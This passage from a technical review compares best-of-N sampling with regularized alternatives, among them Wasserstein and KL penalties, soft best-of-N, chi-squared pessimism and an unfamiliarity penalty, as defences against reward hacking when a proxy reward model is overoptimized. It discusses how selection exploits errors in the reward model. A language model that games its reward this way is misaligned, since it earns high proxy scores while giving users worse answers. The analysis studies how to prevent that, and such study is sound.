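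This result weakens the case that closeness to the reference policy is what matters. Ichihara and colleagues derive the length rule by rewarding distance from a distribution over the N samples in which each answer's probability is inversely proportional to its length. They measure distance by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here equals one minus the answer's probability. Mistral also gives short answers higher probabilities, so the rule tends to favour answers with lower probability under the model. RBoN-KL, which favours answers with higher probability, did worse.

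The length rule works where the proxy scores longer answers too low. Over all samples, length correlated with the gold reward at only about 0.1. Among the five answers that OASST scored highest, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.28 on the three test sets, so choosing a longer one of these tended to raise the gold reward. For SHP-Large's top five on AlpacaFarm and helpfulness, the correlation was −0.04, and the length rule gained almost nothing. It is uncertain whether the longer answers were really better, because Eurus may have the same bias towards length as the human annotators.

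### Comparing the two sets of results

The original work presents RBoN-WD as a significant improvement, but in the retest it was barely ahead of BoN in most settings. The different measures of success are a more likely cause than the method, which hardly changed. For the nine combinations of test set and proxy on which Mistral was tested both times, tuning chose the same β for RBoN-WD in six and values within a factor of two in the other three.

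Unlike a win rate, the mean gold reward takes into account how much better or worse each answer is. Suppose a penalty changes the choice on 10 of 100 prompts, making the answer 3 points better on five and 1 point worse on the other five. The mean gold reward rises by 0.1, but the win rate is 50%. A penalty that occasionally prevents a very bad answer but causes many small losses would look good by the mean and useless by the win rate. Which measure is right depends on how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

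Ties also pull the win rate towards 50%. If a rule selects the same answer as BoN on 90% of prompts and a better one on 60% of the rest, its win rate is 51%.

Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Without ties, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points on 805 prompts and 1.6 points on 1,000. Ties reduce the error, to 0.8 points if two rules agree on 80% of AlpacaFarm prompts. A score of 52.5% could be a real improvement or noise, depending on how often the two rules chose differently. The win rates of 62.2% and 57.1% on harmlessness are more than four standard errors above 50% even without ties.

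RBoN-KL scored between 13.9% and 50.0% in the retest, and the range of β values explains much of this poor performance. Ichihara and colleagues allowed no β below 0.0001, and tuning chose that minimum in all fifteen settings. Every value tuned for Mistral in the original work was smaller, and several were 0. Even at 0.0001, the penalties on two answers to the same prompt can differ by half a reward point. That could easily outweigh the difference in proxy scores if those scores lie close together, as the SHP models' scores seem to. With the SHP proxies, RBoN-KL did worse than random choice in all six settings, which is consistent with it mostly choosing short, probable answers. The retest therefore shows that RBoN-KL fails when β is too large, but it did not test the β values that had worked before.

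Both sets of experiments used small models that are now old. Ichihara and colleagues also tried Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and RBoN-WD again outperformed the baselines with Qwen on AlpacaFarm. Even these models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of any benefit for the much stronger models of 2026 is unknown.

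## Why a penalty might help, and other ways to limit overoptimization

Jinnai and colleagues proposed their penalties as a heuristic. Ichihara and colleagues later offered a theoretical reason for them: a policy with a penalty achieves the best worst-case result when the proxy reward's errors stay within certain limits. This guarantee covers policies that randomize, not the original rule, and the randomized versions did no better than BoN in tests. Later methods limit overoptimization by capping how far selection can raise an answer's probability, or by penalizing answers that the reward model is likely to score incorrectly.

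### The penalty as protection against the worst case

Suppose that an adversary chooses the reward model's errors. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer, so that the true reward is R(x, y) − Δ(x, y). The policy must earn as much true reward as it can, knowing that the adversary will pick the most damaging errors from a permitted set. Using an earlier theorem by Rob Brekelmans and colleagues, Ichihara and colleagues showed that the RLHF objective with a KL penalty has the same solution as this problem if the set contains every Δ for which

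Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(Δ(x, y)/β) ≤ 1, summed over the possible answers.

The sum is 1 when there are no errors, so the adversary can overrate some answers only by underrating others. It can overrate an answer of probability p by at most β log(1/p). At β = 1, this limit is 0.7 points for an answer the model gives half the time and 6.9 points for one it gives once in a thousand. Using the KL penalty therefore means assuming that large errors occur only on rare answers.

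The limit β log(1/p) is also the penalty in RBoN-KL, so an answer's RBoN-KL score is the lowest true reward that a policy always giving that answer could earn. Randomizing among answers offers better protection. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, both have a proxy reward of 2, and β is 1. A policy that always gives the same answer might earn only 2 − log 2, or about 1.3, but one that gives each half the time earns at least 2 on average, because the adversary cannot overrate both. The theorem's guarantee is for the best policy of any kind, which usually randomizes, so Ichihara and colleagues say it does not apply directly to RBoN.

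The exponential in the condition makes it very sensitive to large errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, extreme ones are common enough to make the sum infinite at every β, so no KL penalty is strong enough to satisfy the condition. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that RLHF with a KL penalty can still lead to reward hacking in this case.

For the Wasserstein penalty, the limit on the adversary is

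|Δ(x, y) − Δ(x, y′)| ≤ C(y, y′), for every pair of answers,

where C is again the distance between two answers. The policy loses β times the difference between the average Δ of its own answers and the average Δ of the reference policy's answers. Similar answers must therefore have similar errors, and the adversary does damage only by overrating the policy's answers more than typical ones. This is a reasonable description of a reward model that misjudges a whole approach to a question. It does not describe one that gives extra points for bullet points, which barely change the embedding.

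The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and cosine distance does not. Two embeddings at right angles are 1 apart, but each is only 0.29 from an embedding halfway between them. If answers with all three embeddings are among the samples, the errors on the outer two can differ by at most 0.59, but the penalty can be based on the full distance of 1, so it can exceed the worst case it is supposed to equal. Using the angle between the embeddings as the distance would fix this.

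Neither theorem shows whether real reward models make errors within these limits. Ichihara and colleagues did not check this and list it as a limitation. They also warn that guarding against the worst case makes the choice of response too conservative when the proxy is already good.

### The randomized versions

Ichihara and colleagues built stochastic versions of both rules to match the theory. Each version finds the best probability distribution over the N samples, then draws the answer from it. In the same fifteen settings as the 2025 retest, win rates against BoN were 49.5% to 51.2% for the stochastic Wasserstein version and 1.4% to 42.3% for the stochastic KL version.

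The stochastic version of RBoN-WD lost the original's one clear advantage. On harmlessness with the SHP proxies, where RBoN-WD had done best, the stochastic version scored 51.2% and 49.8%. The way it chooses answers may explain this. If every sample is weighted equally, the best distribution comes from picking a sample y_i at random and replacing it with the sample y_j that maximizes R(x, y_j) − β · C(y_i, y_j). When β is large, the distance penalty outweighs any gain in reward, so the rule returns the random sample. RBoN-WD with a large β returns the most central sample, which is usually a better answer. In the earlier example with four answers, RBoN-WD at β = 5 returns A, the best of the ordinary answers, whereas the stochastic version returns each of the four equally often. For the stochastic version, β was accordingly tuned to 0.0001 in both SHP harmlessness settings, which makes it almost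 identical to BoN.

The KL version did worse than returning a random sample in ten of the fifteen settings. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the reward errors may have exceeded the limits in the theorem, and that the model's probabilities are a poor guide to quality. A further likely reason is that this rule, like RBoN-KL, counts the reference probability twice. It gives each sample a weight of

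π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β),

which is the RLHF formula for all possible answers, although the samples already come from the reference policy.

Suppose half of a model's answers are short, spread evenly over 10,000 texts, and the other half are long, spread evenly over 10 million. About half of 128 samples will be short. If all the rewards are equal, the RLHF solution is the reference policy, which gives a short answer half the time. Choosing a sample at random does the same. However, each short text is 1,000 times as probable as each long one, so weighting the samples by probability returns a short answer 99.9% of the time. With real answers the differences in probability are far larger, so the rule will nearly always return the most probable sample unless the reward term outweighs them.

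Double counting cannot fully explain the low scores. At β = 0.0001, the smallest value tested, the formula multiplies the reward by 10,000, so the rule should behave much like BoN and score nearly 50%. Yet tuning selected the largest value, 20, in eleven of the fifteen settings, and Ichihara and colleagues suspected that still larger values would do better. Multiplying the reward by β in the code, instead of dividing by it, would produce this pattern, but nothing in the paper confirms that this happened. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the KL objective itself.

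Using the reference probability twice effectively squares it, which makes probable answers even more dominant, as sampling at a lower temperature does. *Temper and Tilt* (2026) deliberately adjusts the reference model's temperature and relates this to the regularization of Jinnai and colleagues.

### Tuning the strength of selection

Soft best-of-N avoids the double counting. It draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(R(x, y)/β) alone. A β near zero gives BoN, and a very large β gives a random sample. For a fixed β, the rule approaches the exact RLHF solution as N grows. Unlike lowering N, raising β weakens the selection without discarding any candidates.

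Khalaf and colleagues use this rule to stop at the hacking threshold, the point beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards, as tuning β in RBoN does. It first converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. For BoN, it then finds the N at which

∫ r(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1,

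where r(u) is the average true reward at that percentile. The factor 1 + N log u is positive only for u above e^(−1/N), which at N = 16 means the top 6% of answers. Increasing N moves probability from the rest to this top group, and the threshold is the point where the move stops paying off. For soft best-of-N, the threshold is the β at which proxy percentile and true reward are no longer correlated among the answers that the rule returns.

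The paper also proposes Best-of-Poisson, a version of BoN in which the number of samples is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. It has only one parameter, and when the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the RLHF solution's at the same average reward.

In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers that Pythia-1.4B gave to one prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy reward rose among the highest-scoring answers. Even when this affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N got about 10% more true reward than BoN once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences labelled by AlpacaFarm's reward model, and for some proxies a quarter of the labels were wrong. Tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak true reward and stayed there in cases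 where BoN's rose and then fell as N grew, but when the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was equivalent to picking an answer at random.

Yu and colleagues consider the improvement over BoN limited. They think this is probably because BoN already stays close to the reference policy in KL divergence.

### Chi-squared pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance. They replace it with the chi-squared divergence,

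D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E[(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − 1)²], with y sampled from π_ref.

Their reason is a short calculation. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, and let C(π) be the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the answers that a policy π gives. This average, which they call coverage, measures how much more likely the policy has made its own answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

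average size of the proxy's error on π's answers ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

The chi-squared divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so a penalty on it directly limits how much a small error on ordinary answers can grow on the selected ones. BoN can make an answer up to N times as likely, so its bound, √N · ε, grows with N.

The policy that solves the new objective gives each sample a weight of

max(0, (R(x, y) − t)/β),

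where t is a cut-off that makes the average weight 1. The algorithm estimates t from the N samples and then goes through samples one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. Answers that score below t are never returned, and above t the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. If rewards range from 0 to 20 and β is 1, this calls for somewhat more than 20 samples. Simulating the KL solution in the same way can take e²⁰, or about 485 million.

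Huang and colleagues prove that no method can always get closer than about √(C · ε²) to the true reward of a comparison policy with coverage C. Their algorithm reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, if β is well chosen. BoN cannot always do so, even with the best N, because its shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. For a fixed β, the algorithm's guarantee holds for every N above a minimum, so extra samples can lower performance, but not below the guaranteed level.

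The measured benefit was smaller than the theory suggests. With 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and OASST as the proxy, BoN lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. Across three sets of test questions and four proxies, the chi-squared method did better in eight of twelve cases, but GSM8K with OASST was the only case in which the error ranges did not overlap. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared method, because it used the best β for that method but kept BoN's N fixed. Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers hide the advantage, since their theory predicts that a well-tuned BoN is nearly optimal on such tasks.

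Like soft best-of-N, this method weights the samples by their rewards alone. For the worked example's four answers with β = 0.5, it would return D, the unusual answer with the highest score, 56% of the time and A 26%. It protects against reward hacking by limiting how often any one answer can be returned, whereas RBoN-WD also uses the similarity between answers to determine which one to penalize.

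### Why win rates favour BoN

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict on BoN than the chi-squared paper, which Block co-wrote. They measure success by win rate against the reference policy. They define the proxy's error, ε_pw, as how often it misorders two of that policy's answers, counting errors that involve ties as half. BoN's shortfall then has two parts. Reward hacking contributes roughly N · ε_pw, and good answers that the samples miss contribute an amount that shrinks as N grows. Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method can guarantee a better balance between the two than BoN with the right N.

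The conclusion changes because a win rate doesn't measure how much worse a bad answer is. If reward hacking replaces a good answer with one 50 points worse on 1% of prompts, the average reward falls by half a point, but the win rate falls by at most one percentage point. That half-point loss could cancel the entire gain from selection. The proofs that BoN is suboptimal rely on rare answers of this kind, whose true rewards are far from their proxy scores.

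Sriraman and Block argue that win rates are often the more natural measure, because reward models are trained on preferences, not true scores. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would also change its squared error without changing BoN's choices.

To stop the hacking term from growing with N, Sriraman and Block propose returning a random answer from the top 1/M of the samples by proxy reward. With M = 16, the answer comes from the top 8 of 128 samples or the top 64 of 1,024. No answer becomes much more than M times as likely as before, so the hacking term stays near M · ε_pw as N grows. The rule needs no embeddings, probabilities or rejection sampling. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than this one on win rate. But someone must choose M, and they expect BoN to remain the usual method wherever performance does not have to hold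 up as N grows.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, return to penalizing individual answers. Their method, called caution, estimates how unfamiliar an answer is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using ordinary answers from the language model and no quality labels. The network predicts well on answers like those in its training data and badly on others, so its error serves as the penalty:

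y_caution(x) = arg max R(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖², over the N samples,

where T is the representation, P is the prediction and λ is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as RBoN, but it compares an answer with typical answers to many prompts instead of with other answers to the same prompt.

The researchers tested caution on the same Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct samples on which BoN's accuracy fell at large N. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives accuracy at N = 512.

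| Task | Reward only (BoN) | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination's highest accuracy across all values of N was 82.6%, compared with 79.3% for BoN, so it raised peak accuracy as well as preventing the later decline. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best.

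In Yu and colleagues' tests, larger predictors had about half the prediction error of most smaller ones but gave lower accuracy, because they also predicted the representations of unusual answers well. Using a random network's representations instead of the reward model's worked much worse.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a fixed format, and the paper's example of a successful correction is a long, wrong answer that ignored the format. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A test on open-ended questions would show whether the penalty also helps with errors in content.

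Yu and colleagues also consider reward-model ensembles, which combine the scores of several models. They object that ensembles require more computation, and they cite a finding by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

Their main experiments compare caution with BoN, not with RBoN-WD. They dismiss RBoN-WD as impractical even for moderate N because its computation grows with the square of N. It grows that fast only if the program compares every pair of answers. With the mean-vector shortcut described earlier, the computation grows in proportion to N.
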